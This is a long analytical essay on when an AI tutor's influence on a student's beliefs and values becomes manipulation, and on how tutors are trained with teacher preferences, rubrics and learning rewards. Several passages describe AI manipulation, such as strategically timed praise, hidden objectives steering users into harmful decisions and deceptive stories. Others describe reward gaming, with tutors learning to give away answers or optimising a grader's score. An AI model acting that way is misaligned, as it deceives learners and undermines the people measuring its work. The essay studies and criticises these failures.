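Suppose Maya, her parents and her school agree that the tutor should get her to a safe pass and, along the way, show her some mathematics she might come to enjoy. The tutor could still pursue that goal by lying to her. Influence on her beliefs or values is legitimate only if it uses means that she and others have good reason to accept, and people disagree about which means those are.

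### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education have debated a similar distinction, between teaching and indoctrination. They have mainly proposed four tests, based on what someone teaches, how she teaches it, what she intends, and what state of mind her students end up in.

Antony Flew defined indoctrination by its content, as implanting doctrines, meaning beliefs that are false or not known to be true. This explains why people worry more about religion and politics than about algebra. But if a teacher punishes students whenever they ask why, and they accept the quadratic formula only because she says so, she has taught them badly in much the same way as an indoctrinator does, even though the formula is true.

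In *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), I. A. Snook argued that a teacher indoctrinates if she intends her students to believe something regardless of the evidence. A hard case is a teacher who grew up in a strict sect and sincerely thinks he is presenting overwhelming evidence. He has no such intention, yet his students may leave just as unable to consider an alternative. The test is even harder to apply to an AI tutor, because it isn't clear what would count as its intention.

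A test that judges teaching by its method rules out threats, mindless drill and anything else that bypasses a student's reasoning. But small children have to learn some things this way, such as staying out of the road, long before they can weigh the reasons. Harvey Siegel argued in *Educating Reason* (1988) that giving a child beliefs without reasons need not be indoctrination if her teachers later help her assess them. The test then applies to a whole course of teaching, so Maya can take a formula on trust tonight if she can ask for its derivation next week.

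In *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017), Rebecca Taylor defends judging indoctrination by its results, specifically by whether the student becomes closed-minded. One awkward case is a student who sees through a determined attempt to indoctrinate her and stays open-minded. The multiplication table is another, because Maya will never seriously reconsider whether 7 × 8 is 56, yet nobody thinks her primary school indoctrinated her.

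These tests were designed for beliefs, and a love of mathematics is neither true nor false, but the tests of method and result still apply fairly well. We can ask whether the tutor showed Maya what there is to enjoy in mathematics, and whether she could still stop liking it.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

Nora Ammann writes about values directly in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* and, at greater length, in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. Her premises are that people's values can change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. She concludes that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

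For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new value is good. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel dozes off at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens carefully for weeks until he hears what a friend hears in the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches one recommended video after another and soon becomes obsessed with jazz.

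Ammann thinks the difference is how far each person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult made that very hard for Elsa. Finley is in between, since nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the feed served the company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive watching. Maya is closer to Finley than to Daniel, because her school chose the tutor and she has shown no interest in coming to like maths.

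A person can't redirect a change that she hasn't noticed. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman and colleagues defend their concern that talking to AI systems can change people's values without their noticing, and so alienate them from their own identity. Another philosopher, Aboodi, has criticised this concern.

Some of Ammann's readers objected that people sometimes want to give up the power to change course. One imagined being paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes a person slightly more like a murderer, and therefore more willing to take another. Someone who foresaw this might sign an agreement restricting their future self. The future self would resent the agreement, and the reader couldn't say whether it was legitimate, even though the person had signed it knowingly. Another reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous.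 If a person would endorse such a change both now and with full information, it seems odd to reject it because they can't turn back.

Ammann saw the appeal of the bridge example but replied, much as Sobel did, that there may be no single fully informed self to consult. She also admitted that her standard would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful.

Another, narrower reply is that a person can direct a change by deciding in advance when she will be free to stop, as Alice did with her rule about fast food. If Maya agrees to two weeks without full solutions, the tutor can hold her to it on Thursday night and she will still be in charge of the change. That seems right as long as she chose the terms, the period is short and it ends automatically. Learning algebra would not be a good enough reason to hold her to it for a year with no way out.

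The opposite failure, preventing a legitimate change, can happen unintentionally. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, Ammann describes how measuring a value can narrow it. Schools use grades partly because they are easy to compare. Students and teachers then focus on grades and pay less attention to what grades leave out, such as curiosity, which makes them less likely to notice that anything is missing. An AI system that maximises the measure can make this worse.

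Suppose Maya's tutor opens every session with her predicted exam mark and then sets whatever exercise will raise it most. The tutor never deceives her, but she could work with it for nine months without seeing a problem chosen only because it was interesting, and she might come to think that her friend who loves geometry is wasting time.

Not every missed opportunity wrongs a student. Ammann claims only that preventing legitimate change is a moral harm in some circumstances, and her clearest case is a society that systematically stops people from pursuing new values. A maths tutor that talks Maya out of joining the maths club because it won't help her in the exam has probably prevented such a change, but one that never mentions poetry hasn't. A developer who forbids the tutor to influence Maya's values at all may well end up with the tutor that only talks about marks.

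### When influence becomes manipulation

Elsa's cult manipulates its members, but it is harder to say when software manipulates someone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements in earlier definitions of manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and finds problems with all four.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. An incentive to manipulate doesn't always lead to manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits without any such incentive, from the novels and web pages it learned to imitate.

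The paper uses "intent" to mean that a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The word is not meant as a claim about the system's mind, and researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. A system may show intent by adapting when its actions have different effects. For example, a developer could try the tutor on simulated students who study less after praise. If the tutor stopped praising them, the praise was probably serving a purpose, whereas continued praise would look like a habit.

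Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. On this account, influence she knows about and agrees to is persuasion, while influence she knows about but doesn't agree to is coercion. Under one definition in the paper, an action harms her if she would have been better off on balance without it. Whether it harms her therefore depends on which changes in her we count as bad.

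Some researchers have tried to avoid that judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative, even if the students had asked for its help.

Suppose the tutor starts Maya on easy problems to build her confidence and doesn't tell her why. Its purpose is covert, and it may have both an incentive and an intent to change how she feels. Yet she probably learns more this way, and human teachers do it all the time. The tutor's secrecy matters less than how it answers if she asks why. She has little to complain about if it tells her the truth and the truth doesn't spoil the effect. But if it says that it picked the problems at random, it has deceived her, which the paper counts as a form of manipulation.

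Praise is more troubling when the tutor uses it strategically. The tutor might tell Maya she has a gift for maths whenever she seems about to log off. She would not know the reason for the timing, and she may lose sleep and come to think too highly of her chances. The tutor could instead point out that she got a sign right today that she had got wrong on Monday. That might also keep her working, and the tutor might say it partly for that reason, but it is true and she can use it.

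Knowing about a tactic doesn't always protect people from it. Maya might know that the tutor praises everyone and still stay for another half hour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases.

The tutor openly withholds an answer until Maya has written one line. If she doesn't agree to this rule, it would be coercion under the paper's classification, which seems too strong. Under another definition in the same paper, coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice, but Maya could open a textbook or ask a friend. The tutor would come closer to coercing her if the school blocked every other source of help and the homework counted towards her final grade. It would manipulate her if it pretended that it couldn't solve the problem.

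Incentive and intent don't separate good tutoring from bad, because both can be present in all these cases, as they are in most deliberate teaching. They are still worth checking, because a system with a hidden aim may find its own tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without needing explicit instructions about which tactics to use. If a developer bans flattery but secretly rewards a tutor for time on the site, the tutor may manipulate students in another way.

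### Limits written as constraints

Kanwal and Tran try to build limits of this kind into the system's objective. Their Constructive Alignment treats alignment as a control problem, in which a system steers something that keeps changing. At each step, the model includes the state of the world, the layers of Maya's preferences, her beliefs, the tutor's action, and the setting of that action, such as whether "show solution" is a large button or a menu item. All of these affect what she will want and believe at the next step. Designers choose the setting, so treating it separately helps to show how much of her behaviour comes from the page layout and how much from what the tutor learned to do.

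Five requirements limit how the system may pursue her well-being.

| Requirement | Constraint | What a designer could measure | What remains to be defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Total conflict between layers of preference, Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ), stays below a limit | How far Maya's choices on Thursday depart from her plans on Sunday | The layers and a way to compare them |
| Reflectively endorsed | Her dissatisfaction with the whole course, judged at the end, stays below a limit | What she says in June | Which alternatives she should compare it with |
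| Epistemically grounded | The expected error in beliefs that shape her preferences never rises | Her forecasts, compared with results | Which beliefs count and what evidence settles them |
| Bounded against manipulation | The gap between her preferences and those she would have under a baseline stays below a limit, both at each step and in total | Survey answers from students randomly assigned to the tutor or the baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and both limits |
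| Empowering | No formula; the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it protects her options | What she can do without the tutor | How unsure it must be, and which options matter |

Here θₜ stands for her preferences at step t, sₜ for her situation and beliefs, D for the conflict between layers, and γ for a number no greater than 1 that can give later conflicts less weight.

Designers could apply the epistemic requirement sooner than the others. Suppose a student, Maya, thinks memorising gives her a 0.7 chance of passing when the true figure is 0.4, so her squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. If the tutor shows her past results and she lowers her estimate to 0.5, the error falls to 0.01. Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences.

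However, the requirement applies at every step, and good teaching may sometimes violate it. Maya correctly believes that practice gives her a 0.8 chance. A hard problem might lower her estimate to 0.6 for a few days, raising the error from 0 to 0.04. If the tutor could foresee this, it would have to avoid the problem, even if struggling with it would teach her a lot. Checking her beliefs once a month would make more sense.

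The effect of a limit on influence depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. Suppose we could score Maya's liking for maths out of ten, and that over nine months it would rise steadily from 2 to 5 with a human tutor and from 2 to 6 with an AI tutor. The monthly gaps between the two scores add up to 5 points. If the AI tutor instead left her at 2, the gaps would add up to 15. A limit of 10 on the total would allow the AI tutor that raised her score and reject the one that left it unchanged. If the baseline were no tutor, and her score would then have stayed at 2, the totals would be 20 and 0, so the same limit would reject the AI tutor that raised her score and allow the one that didn't.

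The formula also compares average preferences. If a tutor had an even chance of raising Maya's liking for maths by 2 points or lowering it by 2, her average would stay the same, and the tutor would seem to have no influence on her. The formula measures only how far her preferences move, so a liking that came from false stories would count the same as one that came from beautiful proofs. The epistemic requirement might rule out the false stories, but it would allow true praise timed to keep her online.

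Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they do not specify the layers, distances, limits or baseline. They also accept that "no intervention" is a poor baseline when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

### Checks on Maya's tutor

A developer can check much of this without a formula for Maya's values. Before her first lesson, the tutor should tell her that it aims to get her to a safe pass and to show her some mathematics that her school hopes she will like. An auditor can compare this statement with the tutor's instructions and with what its developer rewarded in training. A reward for minutes of use, for example, would not match the stated aims.

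The tutor should give its real reason whenever Maya asks, but it doesn't have to explain every exercise, which would be tiresome. To find out whether the tutor's tactics depend on students not knowing about them, a developer could tell a random half of the students in advance how it chooses exercises and when it gives praise. If a tactic stopped working for that half, the tutor should probably drop it.

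Maya also has to be able to contest the tutor's decisions, and her objections have to change them sometimes. If she says she can already factorise, the tutor could set three questions and skip the topic if she gets them right. Her teacher could settle any remaining disagreement. If 200 students objected and the tutor never changed a plan, it would be hard to take its invitation to object seriously.

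A student's school can require her to learn algebra, so she can't opt out of everything an AI tutor does. But she should be able to turn off the puzzles meant to interest her and keep the help with her exam. If she does, the tutor shouldn't plead with her to change her mind or give her worse exercises. If she has committed to a rule, such as two weeks without seeing solutions, it should end on the date she chose.

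An AI tutor's influence should shrink as its student becomes more competent. In September it might pick most of her exercises, decide when she needs a hint and remind her to practise. By May she should be doing most of this herself. The developer can track how many problems she starts without help, and have the tutor hand over more decisions as the number grows. Hours of use are a poor measure of her reliance on the tutor, since she might spend longer on maths in May because she likes it.

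These checks apply only to methods, so a bad goal can still pass them. A school could openly announce that it wants obedient students, explain why and hear their objections. The checks also suit a sixteen-year-old better than a seven-year-old, who would need an adult to read the tutor's statement and argue on her behalf.

### What official rules require

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which it published in February 2025, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

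- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The Commission says it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data (citing Carroll et al., 2023) or from gaming human feedback. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot leads users to exercise without rest or water until they suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual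 turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban requires significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover most bad tutoring. Suppose Maya's tutor invents stories about students who failed, and she gives up two evenings a week to do exercises because of them. The tutor has deceived her and probably changed her decision, but losing two evenings a week is unlikely to count as significant harm. Lasting anxiety caused by the stories might count. The Commission notes that psychological harm can build up over time, and that a harm that seems minor for most people may be significant for a child.

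The same article also bans systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age. It bans inferring emotions in schools too, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tutor that read Maya's face through a webcam to time its praise could break the law even if the praise did her no harm.

These bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The EU has since added two more bans, which concern sexual imagery rather than teaching and apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

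In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets much stricter product safety standards for tutors, although they are guidance, not law. In the January 2026 version, the Department expects products not to flatter or deceive students, motivate them through guilt or fear, press them to conform, or express unjustified confidence. A breach doesn't require proof of significant harm, so the invented stories would breach the standards. MacIntyre's sweets for playing chess would probably breach them too, because rewards must be low-stakes, like a completion badge, and unrelated to real-world benefits.

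The Department also expects a tutor to begin with hints, ask for an attempt, and show a full solution only after the student has genuinely tried. The tutor shouldn't try to prolong use, for example by responding differently when a student tries to end the conversation. Suppliers should state what the product is for and have a formal complaints procedure, but that procedure is for safety problems and wouldn't help Maya dispute her study plan.

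Some of the expectations conflict if read literally. The Department rules out "persuasive strategies" and threats to withhold benefits, yet it wants tutors to withhold solutions until students try. Its examples suggest that it objects to pressure, not to honest reasons or a plain rule, but developers have to infer this. It also expects tutors not to give complete worked examples by default, except in specific cases. That looks too strict for beginners. In a 1985 study of algebra learning, Sweller and Cooper found that students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster than students who had practised by solving problems.

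Tutors should also record when students let the system think for them, and report this to teachers. Maya's teacher could use these records to see whether she needs less help over the year. But if Maya knows that her teacher will hear about every request for a solution, she may stop asking even when she is really stuck.

Suppliers may need time to meet the standards. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomes the new sections on manipulation and cognitive development but suspects that many tools now in schools don't yet comply with them. The Department is working with the University of Oxford to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*.

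## Training tutors on teachers' judgements and on measured learning

A developer could agree with everything the Department expects and still end up with a tutor that hands out solutions, because the underlying language model was trained on the preferences of people who like getting them. Written instructions help, but a model may follow them unevenly. To change the tutor's behaviour more reliably, the developer has to turn the goal into a training signal, a number that rises when the tutor does what it should. One option is to keep comparing pairs of replies but have teachers pick the better one. Another is to reward the tutor when its students do better on their own.

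### Letting teachers pick the better reply

Suppose the developer collects chats in which students got stuck and shows teachers two possible replies to each, a full solution and a hint. The teachers pick the hint 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 in favour of the hint, and training then works as it did with students' choices. At a penalty strength of b = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a hint by (0.8 / 0.2)⁴ = 256. A tutor that began with an even split would then give hints 99.6% of the time.

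A tutor trained on teachers' judgements instead of students' learns to withhold solutions rather than give them, but training still exaggerates the judges' preference. When teachers did choose the solution, they may have had a good reason, such as a student who had been stuck for an hour. If the reward model can detect such reasons from the chat, the tutor can learn to make the same exceptions. Otherwise, the tutor will almost never give a solution.

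Comparisons by real teachers are slow and expensive to collect. Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate theirs instead in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 played a student with a biology question, and two tutors replied. One was also GPT-4, instructed to break the problem into steps and give a solution only after several failed attempts. The other was a smaller model trained to imitate such conversations. Each tutor also labelled its reply with its assessment of the student's answer, the action it was taking and the stage they had reached in the problem. If the two tutors differed on any label, the researchers recorded GPT-4's reply as the better one.

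They then used these pairs to train the smaller model, mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two similar methods. DPO makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, without fitting a separate reward model. On new conversations, a version of Meta's Llama model matched GPT-4's labels 77% of the time, up from 64% before this training.

No teacher compared any replies, so the training data record what GPT-4 would do. Preference training (DPO) also contributed less than the paper suggests, because most of Llama's shift towards hints came from imitating conversations with a patient tutor. The researchers measured how unexpected a hint and a direct solution were for each model, with lower scores for more expected text. Llama's scores were originally about equal, at 2.02 for a hint and 2.04 for a solution. Imitation training moved them to 1.77 and 2.44, and DPO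 then moved them only to 1.70 and 2.45.

### What a rubric leaves out

Another approach is to write criteria for good teaching and have a model score replies against them. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o check whether each reply was accurate, moved the student forward, identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. GPT-4o then gave an overall score out of 10. A separate model predicted whether the student's next answer would be correct. The researchers combined the two scores to create preference pairs and trained a small model on them with DPO.

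| Source of the tutor's replies | Rubric score | Predicted chance of a correct next answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 6.97 | 0.45 |
| Small model imitating the human tutors | 4.73 | 0.47 |
| Small model imitating GPT-4o | 8.93 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 9.40 | 0.49 |
| Small model trained on both signals | 9.37 | 0.65 |

The comparison between the two imitators is the most informative. Imitating GPT-4o instead of people nearly doubled the small model's rubric score but didn't change the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct. According to this predictor, then, a tutor can get much better at what the rubric describes without making the student more likely to answer correctly next. GPT-4o was also the grader, and it scored its own replies highest. The human tutors were crowd workers talking to a simulated student, so their low score is weak evidence about teachers.

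The 0.65 in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that predicted students' answers for this test had also helped choose the training pairs. The tutor may have learned to produce what that model scores highly.

Teachers who watch a lesson can catch problems that a rubric misses. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform gave either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human working alone or LearnLM, with a human tutor approving, editing or replacing each message it drafted before the pupil saw it.

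The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. Their most common reason for editing a draft was pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM had instructions to teach by asking questions, and it sometimes kept asking after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. Each of those questions might score well on a rubric applied to one message at a time, even though there were too many of them.

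Edits like these could supply the teacher comparisons that Sonkar and colleagues lacked. A developer could treat each of the 926 edited messages as better than the draft it replaced. The tutor made each edit while a real pupil waited, and probably knew more about that pupil than a judge comparing two replies would.

Pupils corrected their original mistake 93.0% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor alone, and 65.4% after a hint. On the first question of the next topic, their success rates were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2%, respectively. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on that question is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Tutors supervised LearnLM in the trial, and their changes to its pacing may have contributed to its results. Without supervision, some pupils might have lost patience and stopped engaging.

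### Rewarding what a learner can do alone

A developer who wants Maya to pass an exam could reward the tutor for her learning gain:

reward = later score without the tutor − starting score.

If Maya scores 35 in September and 62 in May, the tutor's reward is 27. Subtracting the starting score doesn't change which way of teaching Maya produces the highest reward, because the tutor can't alter a test she has already taken. It does help the developer compare her with students who began at 10 or 60. The tutor shouldn't give the starting test, since it could then increase its reward by making her do badly.

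The developer has to wait months for this reward, and may have replaced the underlying model before it arrives. Shortening the wait makes training faster but gives less weight to what students will remember.

Chance also affects both scores. If luck on the day shifts each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in one student's gain has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points. If one version of the tutor teaches 3 points more than another, the developer needs about 350 students on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming every student would otherwise gain the same amount. That is for only one comparison, and training a model may involve thousands of adjustments.

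Even a precisely measured gain doesn't show which replies helped. If the tutor sends Maya 25 replies an evening, four evenings a week, for 36 weeks, it receives one number for all 3,600 replies, so a superb explanation in October gets the same credit as a confusing one in February.

The test can also reward the wrong kind of teaching. Suppose it has ten questions, eight in a form that appears every year and two that are new. Maya starts with a 30% chance of answering each familiar question correctly and a 10% chance on each new one, so her expected score is 2.6. Six hours of drilling would raise her chance on familiar questions to 95% but leave the new ones at 10%, for an expected score of 7.8. Six hours of teaching her why factorising works would raise her chance to 70% on familiar questions and 60% on new ones, for an expected score of 6.8.

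Suppose that six weeks later the drilled Maya's chance of answering familiar questions correctly has dropped to 50%, while the taught Maya's chances have dropped only to 65% and 55%.

| How the tutor spends six hours | Gain on the usual test the next day | Gain on the usual test six weeks later | Gain the next day on ten new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling familiar questions | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
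| Teaching the idea | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

A reward based on the first column would train the tutor to drill. In this example, drilling gives better results on a next-day test whenever more than two-thirds of the questions are familiar. Testing students six weeks later or using new questions would reverse the result.

But Maya's exam in June may be just as predictable as the usual test. If she only wants to pass and never use algebra again, drilling in the last week may serve her best. Her teacher would probably object that she hadn't learned the subject. Choosing the test therefore settles part of the disagreement about what the tutor is for, perhaps without anyone noticing.

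### Simulated students

Developers can avoid waiting for real exams by having the tutor teach a language model that simulates a student. Scarlatos and colleagues use the most immediate outcome, which is whether the student will answer the next question correctly. They score each reply as a weighted average of the predicted chance of a correct answer and the reply's rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, with equal weights.

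Suppose Maya has misread a problem. A searching question has a 0.4 chance of a correct answer and a rubric score of 0.9, while a much easier question has a 0.95 chance and a rubric score of 0.6. If the two measures are averaged, the searching question scores 0.65 and the easier one about 0.78. Training would favour the easier question, even if the searching one would show Maya what she misunderstood. The researchers include the rubric partly to discourage oversimplification, but whether it does depends on how much weight they give it.

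Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, reward whole conversations. A tutor model talks to a student model about a maths problem for up to 16 turns, and the student then makes several attempts at the answer. Other models judge whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. The reward is

share of correct answers − λ, if any judge rejects the conversation,

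and just the share of correct answers if they all accept it. Here λ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose giving away the solution guarantees a correct answer, while a good hint leads to one 40% of the time. Giving it away then earns 1 − λ and hinting earns 0.4. At λ = 0.5, the tutor still does better by giving the solution, but at λ = 0.75, it does better by hinting. The researchers trained versions with different penalties:

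| Penalty λ | Rise in the student model's solve rate, in points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The results don't change smoothly with λ, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. The first row is clear, though. When the reward depended only on the student's success, the tutor learned to give away the answer. At the opposite extreme, a version trained only on the judges' approval raised the solve rate by just 7.6 points, compared with 12.6 and 20.5 for similar versions also rewarded for correct answers.

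The researchers assign credit by generating eight conversations about each problem and comparing their rewards. Training makes every tutor reply in an above-average conversation more likely, including any bad ones. Over many conversations, the bad replies should tend to lose this accidental credit. A developer can run that many conversations with a simulated student, but not with Maya.

The main weakness is the final test, in which the student model attempts the same problem again with the conversation still available to it. Nothing in the model itself has changed. This is more like letting Maya redo question 6 with her notes open than like testing her in June. The test therefore doesn't measure whether learning lasts, although the researchers describe the reward as mirroring "authentic long-term learning outcomes".

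Results with simulated students may also be a poor guide to results with real ones. In this test, the newer of two versions of LearnLM raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points, far less than most of the researchers' own tutors did, yet real pupils did well with LearnLM in the UK trial. These findings don't contradict each other, because the problems differed and human tutors supervised the pupils' chats. But a tutor that gives students time to think may show little benefit with a simulated student, which can't keep thinking about the problem after the chat ends.

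### Choosing the next exercise

Developers could also train a tutor only to choose the next exercise, without changing how it converses, so that it has far fewer decisions to learn. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei.

Their program estimates where a student started on a topic, how far she could get and how fast she learns. After each exercise, it updates these estimates, partly from a language model's assessment of how many serious attempts she made and how good her questions to the chatbot were. It then simulates many sequences of exercises at four levels of difficulty, finds the one with the highest predicted performance, and sets only the first exercise in it before planning again.

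All students had the same lessons and chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned half to the program and half to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with the program scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without devices, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The program had maximised its own estimate of mastery, not exam marks, so the exam was a reasonably independent check.

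The researchers equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The outlet also noted that no peer-reviewed journal had yet published the paper and that the students had volunteered for a course that could help their college applications. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

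Both groups completed about the same number of exercises, but the students with the program spent longer on them. According to The Hechinger Report, they practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the other group, or at least five extra hours over ten modules. Chung and colleagues find that the extra engagement statistically accounts for nearly all the gain, but they caution that they didn't randomise how long students worked.

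A reward based only on exam scores does not account for those hours. If the extra five hours raised Maya's score by 4 marks, they would be worth it only if she valued an hour at less than 0.8 marks, and the developer would have to ask her whether she does.

### The tutor that students rated lower

Students don't always resist a more effective tutor. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students study one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in an active class. The students' median gain was about twice as large with the tutor, and they felt more engaged. Burns notes in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (2026) that the tutor's instructions included step-by-step solutions to keep its explanations accurate. However, the tests came right after each lesson, and the trial doesn't isolate the effect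 of the AI because students with the tutor could also work at their own pace.

A longer comparison shows why students' reactions can still mislead a developer. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in a graduate robotics course to one of two tutors for three lab sessions over six weeks. A Socratic tutor answered requests with questions that led students to work out their own solutions. A prompt-refinement tutor checked whether a request was clear and showed an intention to learn. If not, it suggested two better versions, and it answered once the request met the standard. Both tutors used GPT-5 and the same course materials.

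The Socratic group did 0.8 standard deviations worse on the lab tasks in the first session. The groups did about equally well on them in the second and third. Gains on tests of understanding didn't differ in the first two sessions, but the Socratic group gained 0.72 standard deviations more in the third.

That last result is less secure than it sounds. The Socratic group had started the third session 0.52 behind, so it finished only about 0.2 ahead. If some of its students had been unlucky on the first test, they would have tended to improve anyway. The tests also differed in format, as the first asked for written explanations and the second was multiple choice.

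Students rated the Socratic tutor lower than the prompt-refinement tutor for helping them learn and for helping them write useful prompts. They also tended to find it less effective for solving the tasks, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The prompt-refinement tutor may have felt more efficient because it did some of the work for them. In the third session, students pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested requests unchanged. A developer who trained on these ratings would have favoured the prompt-refinement tutor.

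The most interesting difference appeared after both tutors had gone. For a three-week project, 52 students used a version of the chatbot with no teaching restrictions. The researchers sorted them by the kinds of requests they made:

| Main use of the unrestricted chatbot | Students who had the Socratic tutor | Students who had the prompt-refinement tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the material | 13 of 29 | 4 of 23 |
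| Getting code written, with clear requests | 14 of 29 | 11 of 23 |
| Fixing errors, with vague requests | 2 of 29 | 8 of 23 |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.017), although there had been no significant difference in the third guided session. Six weeks of being asked questions may have taught students to ask better ones, whereas the tutor designed to improve students' requests left more of them making vague ones. If Maya responded similarly, she might ask a general chatbot why a method works even when she could ask for the answer.

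The evidence for this is still limited. The researchers assigned the tutors at random, but students chose whether to use the chatbot for the project, so those who used it may have differed between the groups. Teams with more students who sought understanding got better marks in an oral exam than teams with more students who mainly fixed errors. Yet Brender and colleagues report that students who had used the Socratic tutor did not get better project marks overall.

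### Pupils who never use the tutor

All these designs need students to use the tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform with pupils in the first to fifth grades. Control pupils were supposed to use the platform by themselves in at least two half-hour sessions a week. Only 60.7% in one school district and 53.3% in the other ever used it. Across all control pupils, including those who never logged in, average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. The company behind the platform says pupils typically begin to benefit at around 30 minutes a week.

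The other pupils worked in small groups with a human helper who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. The helpers increased use by about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, even though check-ins and reflection took up part of each session. Pupils read 71% and 80% more stories, but they started from such a low base that their reading scores didn't improve.

Children this young don't usually control their timetable, so when pupils didn't use the platform, that may reflect how schools ran the sessions as much as what the pupils wanted. Whatever the reason, a better-trained tutor can't help a child who never opens it. The control pupils who did use the platform tended to be higher achieving and were less likely to receive special education.

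Training can also go wrong when students stop using the tutor. Suppose a developer gives two versions of a tutor to 100 students each. With the stricter version, 50 students continue and gain 12 marks on average. With the gentler one, 90 continue and gain 8 on average. If those who stop gain nothing, the average gain across all 100 students is 6 marks with the stricter version and 7.2 with the gentler one. A reward based only on students who continue would still favour the stricter version, and could even teach the tutor to drive away students who learn slowly.

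The developer should therefore test everyone who received the tutor, including those who stopped using it. Maya's dislike of endless questions would then also count against the tutor if it led her to quit.

### Looking for changes that last

None of these trials measured what students cared about months later. The UK trial followed pupils only to their next topic, Chung and colleagues stopped measuring at the final exam, and Robinson and colleagues measured reading. Brender and colleagues came closest, because they watched what students did once nobody was guiding them. But a habit of asking good questions isn't the same as valuing robotics, and they observed the habit for only three weeks.

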